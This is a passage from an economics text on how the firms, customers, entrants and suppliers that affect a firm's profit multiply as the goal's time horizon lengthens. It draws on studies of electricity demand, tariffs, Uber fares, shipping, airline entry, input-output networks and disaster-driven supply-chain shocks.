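The researchers estimated the elasticities by comparing communities where the price fell by different amounts, so the elasticities aren't simply the ratio of the two averages.

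The elasticity roughly tripled in two years, but the extra electricity use peaked in the first year. ComEd's expensive contract ended in June 2013, so prices fell in the other communities too and the price gap narrowed. The gap in electricity use narrowed more slowly, which made the later elasticities look larger. Deryugina and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that separates recent price changes from older ones. It gave an elasticity of −0.08 for the first six months after a price change and −0.21 for months 19 to 24. This growth is smaller than in the first estimates but still substantial. They also forecast an elasticity of about −0.35 after ten years by extending a fitted curve well past the end of the data.

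New appliances can't account for all of the difference in use. By a rough calculation, households would have had to replace 20% to 40% of their appliances in two years to produce it, and the normal rate is 5% to 20%. Habits, insulation and people gradually noticing the lower price probably explain some of the rest. Use began to rise before the price fell, either because residents were planning ahead or because they thought the new price had already started.

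Other responses grow at different rates, and some hardly grow. Deryugina and colleagues cite Karlan and Zinman, who found that the interest-rate elasticity of borrowers' demand for loans went from −1.1 in the first year to −2.9 in the third. They also cite Ito, who found that an appliance rebate had about the same effect after three years as after one.

### Tariffs and trade

International trade adjusts more slowly. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) measures how imports respond to tariffs (taxes on imports), using data on 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018.

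Simply comparing tariffs and imports would be misleading, because a surge of imports can lead domestic producers to lobby for a higher tariff. Boehm and colleagues got around this by using a World Trade Organization rule that a member must charge the same tariff on a product to all other members, except those with which it has a special trade agreement. If the United States changed its tariff on shoes because of imports from China or Vietnam, the new rate would also apply to Portugal, whose shoe exports were probably too small to have influenced the decision. The researchers compared what happened to the exports of these minor suppliers with what happened to those of countries that had special agreements, such as Canada and Mexico.

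One year after a tariff change that raised the cost of importing by 1%, the value of imports, excluding the tariff, was 0.76% lower. It was 1.02% lower after three years, 1.24% after five, 2.06% after seven and 2.12% after ten. These figures account for governments later reversing about a quarter of the average change.

How much the response grew depends on which suppliers the researchers counted as minor. They normally excluded an importer's ten largest. When they excluded only the five largest, the elasticity went from −0.67 after one year to −1.48 after ten. When they excluded none, it went from −0.62 to −0.87, though these two estimates are the most exposed to the lobbying problem. Long-run elasticities also vary by product, from −0.75 to about −5. The slow growth in the response therefore seems well established, but −2 is an average and wouldn't be a safe forecast for a particular exporter.

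### Larger responses and more actors

These elasticities do not measure how many actors are involved. The Illinois figures compare the same communities over time, and residents could use more electricity without anyone new becoming involved. If the power company's one-year goal already depended on its customers as a group, a threefold increase in their response makes them matter more but does not increase the number of actors the goal depends on.

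The trade figures are harder to interpret. Boehm and colleagues explain them with a model in which the value of exports is

X = p × q × n

Price p and quantity q change at once, while n changes slowly. In one version of the model, n is the number of firms that export. In another, it is the share of foreign customers that a single firm has reached. Both versions can produce the same rising elasticity, but only the first involves more firms. Boehm and colleagues cite evidence from Ireland that most of the long-run response to tariffs comes from firms that export throughout, while firms starting or stopping exports account for less than 10%.

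A footprint widens only when the choices of someone who was below the threshold rise above it. Suppose the guesthouse is one of 100 identical ones that buy power from the town's only electricity retailer. The retailer buys power at 15p per kWh and raises its selling price from 20p to 30p. Its weekly profit rises from £2,250 to £6,375, then settles at £5,280 once the guesthouses have replaced their dryers.

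That last step depends on the company that rents out dryers. If the efficient model costs an extra £22 a week, the guesthouses take it, but at £27 it would cost more than it saves, and they would keep the old one. The rental company's price changes the retailer's profit by £1,095 a week, but only after the old leases end. The price makes no difference over one year but is worth about £228,000 over five, or 16% of the profit the retailer would otherwise expect, so the rental company belongs to the footprint of a five-year goal. If the guesthouses had to buy their dryers with a loan from the only local bank, the bank would belong to the footprint too.

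If the guesthouses had cut their use to the same 352 kWh just by getting into the habit of hanging more linen, the retailer would have lost the same profit and measured the same elasticity, but neither the rental company nor the bank would have mattered to it.

A single existing customer can also cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% of profit and one hotel group owns ten of the guesthouses. In the first year, the group's decision whether to hang more linen changes the retailer's profit by about 0.6%. Over five years, its decision whether to replace its dryers changes total profit by about 1.6%, so the group enters the footprint. The same decision by an independent guesthouse changes the total by only 0.16%, so that guesthouse stays outside the footprint.

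## Entry and exit of firms

The rental company and the bank in the guesthouse example were in business before the price of electricity rose. Over a few years, a firm's profit can also depend on firms that didn't exist when its owner set the goal. Whether new firms enter depends largely on how well the existing ones are doing.

### How a good year brings in a competitor

A new housing estate brings more customers to a town's only pharmacy. The owner has invested £200,000 that could earn 8% a year (£16,000) elsewhere, and could make £50,000 a year working for someone else. The shop is therefore worth running only if it makes at least £66,000 a year, which is its normal return. If it now makes £100,000, the extra £34,000 gives someone else a reason to open a pharmacy.

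A second pharmacy opens only after an outsider notices that the first is doing well. Small shops rarely disclose their profits, but a wholesaler's salesman can see the orders growing and anyone can see the queue. The outsider then has to raise money, find premises, fit them out, get a licence and hire staff. When the second pharmacy opens, it takes some of the first one's customers, and either shop may cut its prices or stay open later to win them back. Profits fall towards the normal return. If they fall below it, perhaps because the estate turns out smaller than planned or because two newcomers arrive at once, one of the pharmacies eventually closes, usually the one with the highest costs.

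A market has free entry if firms keep entering until another entrant would expect no more than its normal return. "Free" means that nothing blocks the entrant, who still has to pay for the shop. A potential entrant is a firm not yet in the market that would enter if it expected to profit. For the pharmacy, this might be a chain in the next town or an employee thinking about leaving.

### Five firms and a sixth

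In 1838, the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published a model that makes the effect of an entrant easy to calculate. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price settles where buyers will take everything produced. Let the price be *a* minus total output, the cost of each unit be *c*, and each firm's fixed cost be *F* a month, including the normal return.

Selling one more unit earns a firm the margin between price and unit cost. It also lowers the price by 1 on every unit the firm already sells. The firm therefore expands until its margin equals the number of units it sells. With n identical firms selling q units each, the margin is a − c − nq, and setting this equal to q gives

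q = (a − c)/(n + 1)

The margin is the same number, so

profit per firm = ((a − c)/(n + 1))² − F

Grant, Kesternich and colleagues (2019), in *Market Size and Competition*, derive a general version of this formula for any straight-line demand curve.

With a = 80, c = 20 and F = 100, five firms sell 10 units each at a price of 30. Each earns 100 before fixed costs, so all five break even. Then demand rises and a becomes 92.

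| Firms in the market | Monthly profit per firm, a − c = 60 | Monthly profit per firm, a − c = 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 107 |
| 5 | 0 | 44 |
| 6 | −27 | 6 |
| 7 | −44 | −19 |

At the higher demand, each of the five firms sells 12 units at a price of 32 and earns 44 a month above the normal return, which is enough to attract a sixth. Once the sixth opens, every firm sells about 10.3 units and earns about 6 a month above the normal return. A seventh would earn 19 a month below it, so it stays out.

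How much an existing firm earns over a year therefore depends on when the sixth firm opens.

| Sixth firm opens after | Existing firm's profit over one year | Existing firm's profit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 184 | 462 |
| 9 months | 413 | 692 |
| 30 months | 528 | 1,494 |
| Never | 528 | 2,640 |

If a new firm can open in three months, it takes almost two-thirds of the profit that a manager with a one-year target could have made, even though it didn't exist when the year began. If opening takes 30 months, the new firm doesn't affect the manager's one-year result, but it still takes more than 40% of the five-year profit.

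At the start, nobody may know who the sixth firm will be. Suppose several firms could become the sixth, and if one loses interest, another opens a month later. Any one potential entrant's decision then changes an existing firm's profit by about 38, but their decisions together determine whether that firm earns 462 or 2,640 over five years. Listing "potential entrants" as one actor in the footprint may therefore make more sense than guessing which firm will enter.

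Free entry doesn't always push profits down to the normal return, because firms come in whole numbers. A sixth firm breaks even only when a − c reaches 70. At 69, the five existing firms each earn 32 a month, but a sixth stays out because its entry would lower the price enough that it would lose about 3.

Exit is often slower than entry. If demand falls back to its old level after the sixth firm has opened, all six lose about 27 a month. If 70 of each firm's fixed cost of 100 is rent on a lease it can't get out of, a firm that closed would still owe the 70, so it loses less by staying open. A firm can save the whole 100 by closing only when its lease ends. Once one firm closes, the remaining five break even again. The first to leave may be the firm whose lease ends first rather than the one with the highest costs, so the other five firms' profits depend on when that lease ends.

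### Uber drivers and higher fares

Entry can take as little as a few weeks if people need hardly any new equipment. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) examines how drivers' earnings changed when Uber changed its fares, using weekly data from 36 American cities between June 2014 and January 2017. Uber set the basic fare in each city and drivers chose their own hours, so higher fares made driving more attractive without limiting how many people could do it.

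In the study, drivers' hourly earnings were about 6% higher in the first week after a 10% fare rise. By the eighth week, they were about 1% higher, a difference too small to distinguish clearly from no change. Drivers had begun to work more hours, while passengers travelled about 2.5% less, so drivers spent less of each hour carrying passengers.

In the long-run estimates, two changes cancelled the gain from a 10% fare rise. The share of working time that drivers spent with passengers fell by about 7%, and the average surge multiplier, which Uber applies to fares when demand outruns the supply of cars, fell by about 2%. The combined effect is 1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98, or almost exactly 1. Waiting times fell by about 6%, but Hall and colleagues concluded that passengers were probably worse off overall.

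For someone who drives a fixed number of hours, the fare rise adds a much smaller percentage to a year's earnings than to the first week's. If the gain shrinks steadily from 6% to 1% over eight weeks and then vanishes, it adds up to about 0.5% of a year's earnings. It might have been 6% if the other drivers had kept their old hours and passengers their old habits.

These extra hours came partly from more drivers being active, but mostly from each driver working longer. The estimate for new sign-ups was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Similarly, most of the long-run growth in the Irish export example in the previous section came from firms that were already exporting. Existing suppliers who can expand easily may compete away the extra profit before many newcomers arrive.

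Two of the three researchers were Uber employees and shareholders, although the research contract did not allow the company to review the manuscript. Uber chose when and where to change fares. It seems to have based these choices mainly on how busy its drivers were, which the researchers could observe. In the cities where fares changed, earnings had not already been rising or falling. Most of the fare changes were cuts. Cuts and rises had effects of similar size when the researchers examined them separately, so earnings should recover after a cut in much the same way. The earnings figures do not subtract the costs of fuel and wear on the car.

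Hall and colleagues compare their result with earlier research by Hsieh and Moretti on American estate agents, who usually earn a fixed percentage of the sale price. Over ten years, higher house prices didn't raise agents' earnings, because more people became agents and each sold fewer houses.

### Waiting for ships

In bulk shipping, which carries cargoes such as coal, iron ore and grain, a firm that wants to enter usually has to buy a ship. Buying one second-hand changes the ship's owner but not the size of the fleet. A new ship takes 18 months or more to arrive, depending on how busy the shipyards are, according to *Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market*. In April 2025 the average wait for a new bulk carrier was more than two and a half years, the longest in seven years, the shipbroker IFCHOR GALBRAITHS reported in *Average lead time for new bulk carrier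 orders have risen* (2025).

This delay protects the owners of existing ships. When demand rises, they can run their ships harder, but the fleet can't grow until the yards deliver. In *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, Kalouptsidi (2014) estimated the effect of the wait using a model in which ships enter and leave the market. She used second-hand ship prices to work out what buyers expected a ship to earn over its remaining life. In her simulations, prices were lower when the wait was constant than when it lengthened in busy periods, and lower again when there was no wait. Investment was also higher and more volatile. One likely reason is that owners who can get a ship at once will order whenever demand is high, without having to guess whether it will last through a three-year wait.

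The wait for a new ship gets longer when many owners order at the same time, so each entrant's arrival date depends on the other entrants and can also depend on buyers in a different trade. IFCHOR GALBRAITHS attributed the 2025 delays mainly to a shortage of yard capacity and a surge in orders for container ships, which earn shipbuilders higher margins. If container lines had ordered less, new bulk carriers would probably have arrived sooner and competed with the existing ones. A bulk shipowner with a three-year profit target may therefore need to watch the container trade.

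A long wait also makes it easier for too many firms to enter. In the Cournot example with a − c = 72, suppose two outsiders each order a plant, expecting to be the sixth firm and earn 6 a month. Neither plant is visible until both open. The market then has seven firms, and each loses 19 a month until one leaves.

Greenwood and Hanson, in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, found evidence of this kind of mistake among owners of dry bulk ships. When ships' earnings were high, owners paid high prices for second-hand ships, ordered more new ones, and then earned low returns. The data best fit a model in which owners expected strong demand to last longer than it did and partly overlooked their competitors' orders. Those orders affected the owners' long-run profits even when the owners overlooked them.

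When there are too many ships, some can eventually leave the market. The IMF (2026), in a profile of Kalouptsidi, describes a slump in which owners scrapped many vessels. A scrapped ship can't come back when demand recovers, so its owner's decision affects everyone else's profits for at least as long as it takes to build a replacement.

### Airlines that cut fares before Southwest arrived

A potential entrant can affect an existing firm's profit without ever entering the market. Economists have disagreed about how common this is. In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) describe some theories in which the threat of entry is enough to restrain prices and others in which only actual entry matters much. These theories are hard to test because outsiders seldom announce that they are considering entry.

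In *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2005) identified when a threat of entry began by studying Southwest, an American low-cost airline that was expanding quickly. If Southwest already flew from Cleveland and then began flying from Washington Dulles, but not yet between the two, other airlines on the Cleveland–Dulles route could guess that it might enter that route next. Once Southwest served both airports on a route, it had an 18.5% chance of starting to fly that route in a given quarter, about 70 times higher than when it served only one. Between 1993 and 2004, Southwest threatened 704 routes in this way, and it had entered 533 of them by the end of that period.

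By the time Southwest served both airports, the major airlines' fares on the route were 17% lower than two to three years earlier. They were 21% lower when Southwest began flying the route and eventually 29% lower, so more than half of the total fall came before it flew between the two cities. Fares seem to have started falling about nine months before Southwest served both airports. This timing is plausible because Southwest typically announced a new airport about six months ahead, and people in the industry could hear of it sooner.

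Lower costs at these airports don't explain much of the fall in fares. When Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for the same airlines' fares on other routes from the same airports, the estimated fall shrank from 17% to 15%. Fares at neighbouring airports didn't fall. For example, when Southwest threatened a route from Chicago's Midway airport, the airlines flying the equivalent route from O'Hare didn't change their fares.

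The reason the airlines cut fares so early is less clear. In a simple model, cutting prices before a competitor arrives just gives up money. The airlines may have wanted to win regular customers' loyalty before those customers had an alternative. Or they may have hoped to keep Southwest away, although there was little sign that they added seats to do it. Goolsbee and Syverson checked 223 routes that Southwest began flying as soon as it reached the second airport, when it was probably too late to deter it. They found no significant early cuts on those routes, which fits the deterrence explanation, but the data were too limited to show that these routes differed from the others.

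Either reason makes sense only for a manager who will benefit later. A manager judged on this quarter's profit should keep fares high and leave the problem to next year. But Southwest can still affect that manager's results. If United cuts fares now to prepare for Southwest, Continental loses passengers on the same route this quarter. So a firm with a short horizon can depend on a potential entrant when its rivals plan further ahead.

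Later evidence makes the size of the early cuts uncertain. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (Lawford, 2025) repeated the analysis with data from 1999 to 2022. Fares fell by 6–8% before Southwest entered a route and by 16–18% afterwards. The early fall was no longer statistically significant when Lawford accounted for how an airline's fares on one route tend to move together over time. The airlines did add seats early, by 10–40%, in some cases a year and a half before Southwest served both airports.

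The two studies overlap only from 1999 to 2004, so the airlines may have changed their behaviour. The earlier data also have problems, because Southwest reported each leg of a journey as a separate ticket until 1998, and fares on the threatened routes had been falling for up to two years before the threat began. Lawford also cites research by Tan, covering 1993 to 2009, that found no fare cuts in the year before Southwest entered. All of these studies found that fares fell after it entered. The airlines' response to the threat alone is less clear, and they may now rely more on adding seats than on cutting fares.

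### When another competitor makes little difference

In the Cournot example, each new firm lowers the price by less than the one before. Bresnahan and Reiss tested how quickly this effect fades in small American towns. They chose 202 towns, mostly in the West and far from any city, so that residents had few alternatives nearby, and counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in each.

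Bresnahan and Reiss couldn't observe profits, so they estimated how large a town had to be to support one firm, two firms and so on. A town needed about 500 people to support one druggist or tyre dealer, and 700 to 900 to support one doctor or dentist.

A jump in the number of customers each firm needs to survive suggests that the latest entrant has made competition tougher. Suppose one firm needs 2,000 people to cover its fixed costs. Four firms could survive in a town of 8,000 if they all charged the price a single firm would charge. If competition halved what firms earned per customer, each would need 4,000 people, and four would need a town of 16,000.

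The next table gives the number of customers needed per firm after each entry, divided by the number needed before it. The estimates for the four trades come from a version of the study that drops variables with little effect. The last row gives the ratios that Grant and colleagues calculated for the Cournot model.

| | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
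| Dentists | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Tyre dealers | 1.85 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Plumbers | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Cournot model | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.15 |

For doctors, dentists and tyre dealers, most of the change came when the second and third firms entered. The pattern was similar for druggists, but the third firm had a larger effect. For plumbers, the number of firms made little difference.

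Grant and colleagues warn that changes in the ratio are a reliable guide to changes in competition only from the third firm onwards. In the Cournot model, the second firm reduces margins the most, yet the ratio is higher for the third. This limit does not affect the main result, which is that the fourth and fifth firms in these towns appear to have changed competition less than the Cournot model would predict.

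A ratio close to 1 shows that competition has stopped changing but not that it is strong, because four firms that secretly agreed on a price would produce the same ratio. Bresnahan and Reiss therefore asked tyre dealers by telephone what they charged. Prices were about 8% lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one, and the drop seemed to come with the third dealer. But prices in the San Francisco Bay Area, where there were far more dealers, were another 20% lower. Competition had levelled off between three and five dealers and must have increased again at some number above five.

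A later entrant takes customers that existing firms would otherwise have gained, even if it hardly affects prices. Suppose a town with three druggists grows from 3,000 people to 4,000. If a fourth druggist opens, the original three still have 1,000 customers each and charge about the same as before. Without the fourth, they would each have had about 1,333.

If many pharmacists are willing to open a shop there, no one of them matters much to the three existing druggists, because another would soon replace any who dropped out. New shops can therefore open without adding any particular pharmacist to the actors a five-year goal depends on, although the druggists still need to expect that someone will come.

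The kind of firm that enters can matter more than the number already there. In *Entry in Monopoly Market*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1990) found that a second car dealer in an isolated town didn't reduce margins by much. But in their 1991 study, the fourth dealer needed an unusually large increase in town size. This dealer was typically the second to sell General Motors cars, and so the first to compete with a neighbour selling the same make. To the existing General Motors dealer, the fourth entrant may have mattered more than the second or third.

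## Effects that return through other markets

Firms that sell different things can compete for the same workers, premises and materials. A growing firm therefore changes wages, rents and prices in markets where it sells nothing. Some of these changes raise the firm's own costs or alter its sales, often so late that the owner never connects them with the firm's growth.

### A furniture factory that hires 100 people

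Suppose a furniture factory employs 400 of a town's 2,000 workers. Each worker brings in £1,000 of sales a week. £500 of that pays for timber and other materials, £400 is the worker's wage and £100 is profit. The owner has enough orders to employ another 100 people and expects hiring them to raise profit from £40,000 a week to £50,000.

Nearly everyone in the town already has a job, so the factory has to attract people from other employers. Suppose it has to offer another £15 a week to do this, and has to pay its existing staff the same rate. Its 500 workers then cost £7,500 a week more than the owner expected, and three-quarters of the planned gain disappears.

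The bakery and the bus company also have to pay more or manage with fewer staff. Rents go up if some of the new workers move to the town. The sawmill pays overtime to fill the factory's larger orders and charges more for timber. In a few years, though, it may buy a second saw and sell timber for less than before. By then, people from nearby towns may have started commuting, which would partly reverse the rise in wages.

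Customers' incomes change too. If all 2,000 workers get the extra £15, together they have £30,000 a week more to spend. (The town's total income rises by less, because much of this comes out of employers' profits.) If the workers spend 1% of the £30,000 on the factory's furniture, its sales rise by £300 a week and its profit by less than £30, tiny compared with the £7,500 it lost through wages.

A partial equilibrium analysis of the furniture market includes rivals' prices and the entry of new firms. It can also include higher labour and timber costs if the economist assumes that unit costs rise with output, as Marshall did for fishing when crews had to sail further for their catch. It leaves out the effects on the bakery, the landlords and customers' incomes, and any effects these have on the factory in turn. Leaving out local incomes causes little error for a factory that sells most of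 its furniture elsewhere. But an owner who assumes that wages will stay fixed will think the expansion is four times as profitable as it is.

### Rounds of suppliers

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, a way to add up what an order requires from suppliers, their suppliers and so on. Statisticians routinely use it to organise national accounts, according to the textbook *Economic Networks* (2022).

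Let x be a list of every industry's total output, and d a list of final demand, meaning what households, governments and other final users buy. A is a table of what industries buy from each other. The entry in row i and column j is the value of industry i's product that industry j uses to make £1 of its own. All output goes either to other industries or to final users, so

x = Ax + d

Solving for x gives

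x = (I − A)⁻¹d = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + …

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. The term d is the output that final users buy. Ad is what the producers of that output need from their suppliers, and A²d is what those suppliers need from theirs. Each further term adds another round of suppliers.

In the simplest case, every industry spends half its revenue on inputs from one other industry. An extra £100 of furniture orders then has these effects:

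| Round | Industry | Extra output | Share of the total effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Furniture | £100.00 | 50% |
| 2 | Sawmills | £50.00 | 75% |
| 3 | Forestry | £25.00 | 87.5% |
| 4 | Forestry machinery | £12.50 | 93.8% |
| 5 | Steel | £6.25 | 96.9% |
| 6 | Iron mining | £3.13 | 98.4% |
| 7 | Mining equipment | £1.56 | 99.2% |

The total approaches £200, but it counts the timber twice, once as the sawmill's output and again as part of the furniture. The income created, in wages and profits, is £50 + £25 + £12.50 and so on, which adds up to the original £100 of orders.

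The number of industries affected grows with each round, while the extra output shrinks. Four industries produce at least £10 more, seven produce at least £1 more, and ten produce at least 10p more. How far the effect reaches therefore depends on the smallest increase counted.

Real supply chains also contain loops. If the machinery makers spend 1% of their revenue on office furniture, the £100 order eventually brings the furniture industry another 12.5p of sales. The formula assumes that industries use inputs in fixed proportions, that prices don't change and that suppliers can find the workers they need. It would leave out the most important effect in the factory's town, which had no spare workers. It also leaves out the extra spending of people whose incomes rise, unless the economist treats households as another industry.

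### Why later rounds take longer

The table shows which industries a furniture order affects, but the footprint of the factory's goal depends on which industries can affect the factory.

Materials that a firm buys this month may not become finished goods until next season. In the model in *Dynamic Innovation Transmission Through Networks* (2022), inputs take one period to become output, so today's prices depend on what inputs cost last period:

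p_i(t) = k_i + Σ_j w_ij × p_j(t − 1) − z_i(t)

Here p_i is the logarithm of industry i's price relative to wages, w_ij is the share of industry i's costs spent on industry j's product, z_i is industry i's productivity and k_i is a constant. A price rise three stages up the supply chain takes three periods to affect industry i's price.

Suppose each stage takes three months and one industry in the chain permanently raises its price by 10%. Each buyer adds the extra cost to its own price, except the furniture factory, which can't change its price. The factory earns a profit of 10% of revenue and spends half its revenue on materials. The next table shows how much profit it loses if it doesn't expand.

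| Industry that raises its price | Cost reaches the factory after | Loss of one-year profit | Loss of five-year profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmills | 3 months | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Forestry | 6 months | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Forestry machinery | 9 months | 3.1% | 10.6% |
| Steel | 12 months | None | 5.0% |
| Iron mining | 15 months | None | 2.3% |
| Mining equipment | 18 months | None | 1.1% |

With a 1% threshold, the one-year goal's footprint includes three of these industries, and the five-year goal's footprint includes all six. The next industry up the chain would reduce five-year profit by only 0.5%. These figures probably overstate the long-run losses, because within five years the factory could find another sawmill or design furniture that uses less wood.

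Firms also need time to change how much they buy. Liu and Tsyvinski (2023), in *A Dynamic Model of Input-Output Networks*, assume that a firm wastes some of an input while it is increasing its use of it. To use an amount m, it has to buy

s = m × exp(δ × g)

where g is the rate at which its use is growing and δ measures how costly adjustment is. A firm whose use is steady wastes nothing. One that tries to grow very quickly has to buy much more than it can use, so it grows gradually.

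They illustrate this with a chain of industries in which only the first employs workers and each later one uses only the previous one's product. A temporary fall in the first industry's productivity reduces output all along the chain. When productivity recovers, so does the first industry's output, but the second can increase its purchases only gradually, and the third can buy more only as the second produces more. If δ is three months and the shock is small, the equations imply that after three months the second industry has made up 63% of its loss, the third 26% and the fourth 8%. If productivity had fallen temporarily in the last industry instead, the economy would have recovered as soon as productivity did.

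Liu and Tsyvinski applied the model to the United States and calculated how long the economy would take to recover half of its lost output. The average was 4.6 months after shocks to finance, oil and gas extraction, and petroleum and coal products. It was more than twice as long after shocks to the makers of communication equipment, motor vehicles and vehicle parts, whose products pass through more stages before they reach consumers. These times are model estimates that depend on assumed adjustment costs, so the comparison between industries is more informative than the number of months.

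In the model, the size of the final effect of a permanent change in productivity depends on the industry's sales relative to the whole economy, not on the number of stages in the chain, because adjustment costs disappear once firms have finished adjusting. Where in the chain a shock happens therefore matters more for a goal judged soon afterward than for one judged many years later.

### Floods, hurricanes and missing parts

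Researchers can trace these effects using natural disasters, because a hurricane directly damages some firms but not their distant trading partners. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 major disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. American listed companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so the researchers could link suppliers to customers. They left out pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, since the same storm might have hit both.

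When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' annual sales growth fell by two to three percentage points on average. This is a large effect, because the suppliers in the study accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. A carmaker that can't get one cheap part may be unable to finish the car. Customers' growth fell by four to five points when the supplier's industry made mostly specialised goods, which are harder to replace, but there was almost no effect when it made more standard goods.

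The suppliers' sales growth fell in the first quarter after the disaster, but their customers' sales growth didn't clearly fall until the third quarter and fell most in the fourth. When the supplier held large stocks, the fall in its customers' growth came about a quarter later. A purchasing manager could often ignore a flood at a supplier's factory when working to a three-month target, but not an eighteen-month one.

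Barrot and Sauvagnat also found that the customers' other suppliers lost 3.8 percentage points of sales growth, although they didn't trade with the damaged firm. For example, a carmaker that has no gearboxes also stops buying seats. The researchers looked at former and future trading partners to check that the firms weren't simply losing sales in the same disaster-hit places. The effects appeared only while the firms were trading with each other.

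For every dollar of sales that the damaged suppliers lost, customers in the sample lost $2.40. This ratio doesn't measure lost income, because sales figures count the same materials more than once, as in the furniture chain. The customers' sales didn't later rise above their usual level, and their share prices fell by about 1%, so most of the lost sales were probably never made up. The effects were weaker in places that disasters hit often, where firms may have prepared for them.

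### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

Barrot and Sauvagnat didn't find a statistically significant effect on the customers' customers, but few firms in their main data had a known supplier's supplier in a disaster area. In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2020), Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues followed supply chains further, using a Japanese credit agency's records of suppliers and customers for about 750,000 firms. They studied the March 2011 earthquake and the tsunami and nuclear accident that followed. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output.

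The researchers counted the supply-chain links between each firm and the disaster area before the earthquake. They compared firms one to four links away with firms at least five links away, excluding firms headquartered in the four prefectures. In the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for direct customers of disaster-area firms, 2.8 points lower for those customers' customers, and 2.1 points lower for firms four links down the chain. It was 3.1 points lower for direct suppliers, 2.1 points lower for their suppliers, and 1.0 point lower for firms four links up.

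Firms at different distances had grown at similar rates in the year before. Power cuts don't seem to explain the results, because the pattern was similar among firms in western Japan, where the electricity grid runs at a different frequency from the damaged eastern one and can exchange little power with it. When Carvalho and colleagues replaced the real supply links with random ones, the effect almost disappeared. For firms with only one plant, the estimates for direct customers and suppliers fell to 2.3 points, so part of the main estimate may come from larger firms that had plants of their own in the disaster area.

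The losses shrank more slowly from link to link than in the furniture chain, where each loss was half the previous one. On the customers' side, the loss at each further link was about four-fifths of the previous one. Missing inputs can stop production altogether, and a firm may be connected to the disaster area through several suppliers, so cost shares alone are a poor guide to how far a disruption spreads.

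To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues used a general equilibrium model in which the average firm spends half its revenue on inputs, like the industries in the furniture chain. There were too many firms to calculate (I − A)⁻¹ directly, so they added up the first 51 terms of the series, which leaves out less than one part in a quadrillion when the input share is a half. They estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points that year, and that the reduction would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. Both figures depend on the model and on a rough estimate that the disaster destroyed a third of the capital of firms in the area.

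Barrot and Sauvagnat's results fit a model in which firms can hardly replace a missing input, whereas Carvalho and colleagues estimated that firms shift some of their spending to other inputs. The difference may be partly because many of the firms in the second study's Japanese data were small and bought things that were easy to find elsewhere.

### Depending on other markets and changing them

A firm can depend heavily on other markets without being able to change them. The bakery in the furniture town employs five people and makes a profit of £500 a week. The factory's expansion raises their wages by £15 a week each, which costs the bakery £75, or 15% of its profit. The baker can respond to the higher wages without knowing about the furniture orders.

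Suppose the bakery then hires a sixth person. If 100 extra jobs raised the town's wage by £15, one extra job raises it by about 15p. With 500 workers, the factory pays another £75 a week, the same amount its own expansion cost the bakery. But £75 is 0.2% of the factory's profit, so with a 1% threshold the bakery is outside the footprint of the factory's goal, even though the factory is inside the footprint of the bakery's goal.

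The increase in the wage also costs the bakery itself 90p a week, which the baker can safely ignore. For the factory, the equivalent cost was £7,500. In general, if each extra job raises the town's wage by w, a firm that hires h people and ends up with L workers adds

w × h × L

to its own wage bill, on top of the newcomers' pay at the old wage. A firm ten times as large that hires ten times as many people pays a hundred times as much. Relative to its size, that is ten times the burden. Small firms can therefore usually treat wages and prices in other markets as given, as every firm does in Carvalho and colleagues' model, even though shocks several links away affect their sales.

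Economists have debated whether a single firm can noticeably affect a whole economy. According to Barrot and Sauvagnat, Robert Lucas argued in 1977 that the ups and downs of individual firms cancel out, but Xavier Gabaix pointed out in 2011 that the largest firms account for too much of total output for this to happen. If a million equal-sized firms each have sales that vary independently by 10% a year, their combined sales vary by only 0.01%. But if one firm has a tenth of all sales and its sales also vary by 10%, it makes the total vary by 1% by itself. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) review the conditions under which one firm can affect the whole economy, including the role of supply links.

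Larger firms often have more trading partners. The average firm in the Japanese data had about five suppliers, while the 100 firms with the most suppliers each had more than 4,000. A small firm can still have a large effect if it is the only maker of a part that a large firm needs.

A large firm's failure can hurt its competitors, although in the Cournot example in the previous section the remaining firms earned more after one firm closed. In 2008 Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, told a Senate committee that the collapse of one or both of its American rivals would threaten Ford, because 80% of their supplier networks overlapped. If a shared parts maker goes bankrupt after losing General Motors as a customer, Ford loses a supplier.

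Many small firms can have the same effect as a large one if they all make the same choice. Suppose 100 shops in the furniture town, each with five workers, use the same management software. It calculates that at the current wage a sixth worker would add £50 a week to a shop's profit, and all 100 shops hire one. Together, these hires raise the town's wage by £15 a week, just as the factory did. Each shop now pays its six workers a total of £90 a week more than the software calculated, so it ends up £40 a week worse off than before.

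A shop that ignored the software would do even worse. It would still pay about £74 a week more for its five workers, because hiring by the other 99 shops would raise the wage, and it would not gain the £50. No single shopkeeper can prevent the loss by refusing to hire, but the software's developer could, because the software's advice changes the town's wage as much as the factory's expansion did.

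## What keeps the number of important actors small

There are several reasons to doubt that a longer horizon keeps adding actors who matter to a firm's profit. One is that supply-chain effects usually shrink with each round. Shopkeepers make workable five-year plans without thinking about iron mines, and some brands have led their markets for decades.

### What a buyer of tin needs to know

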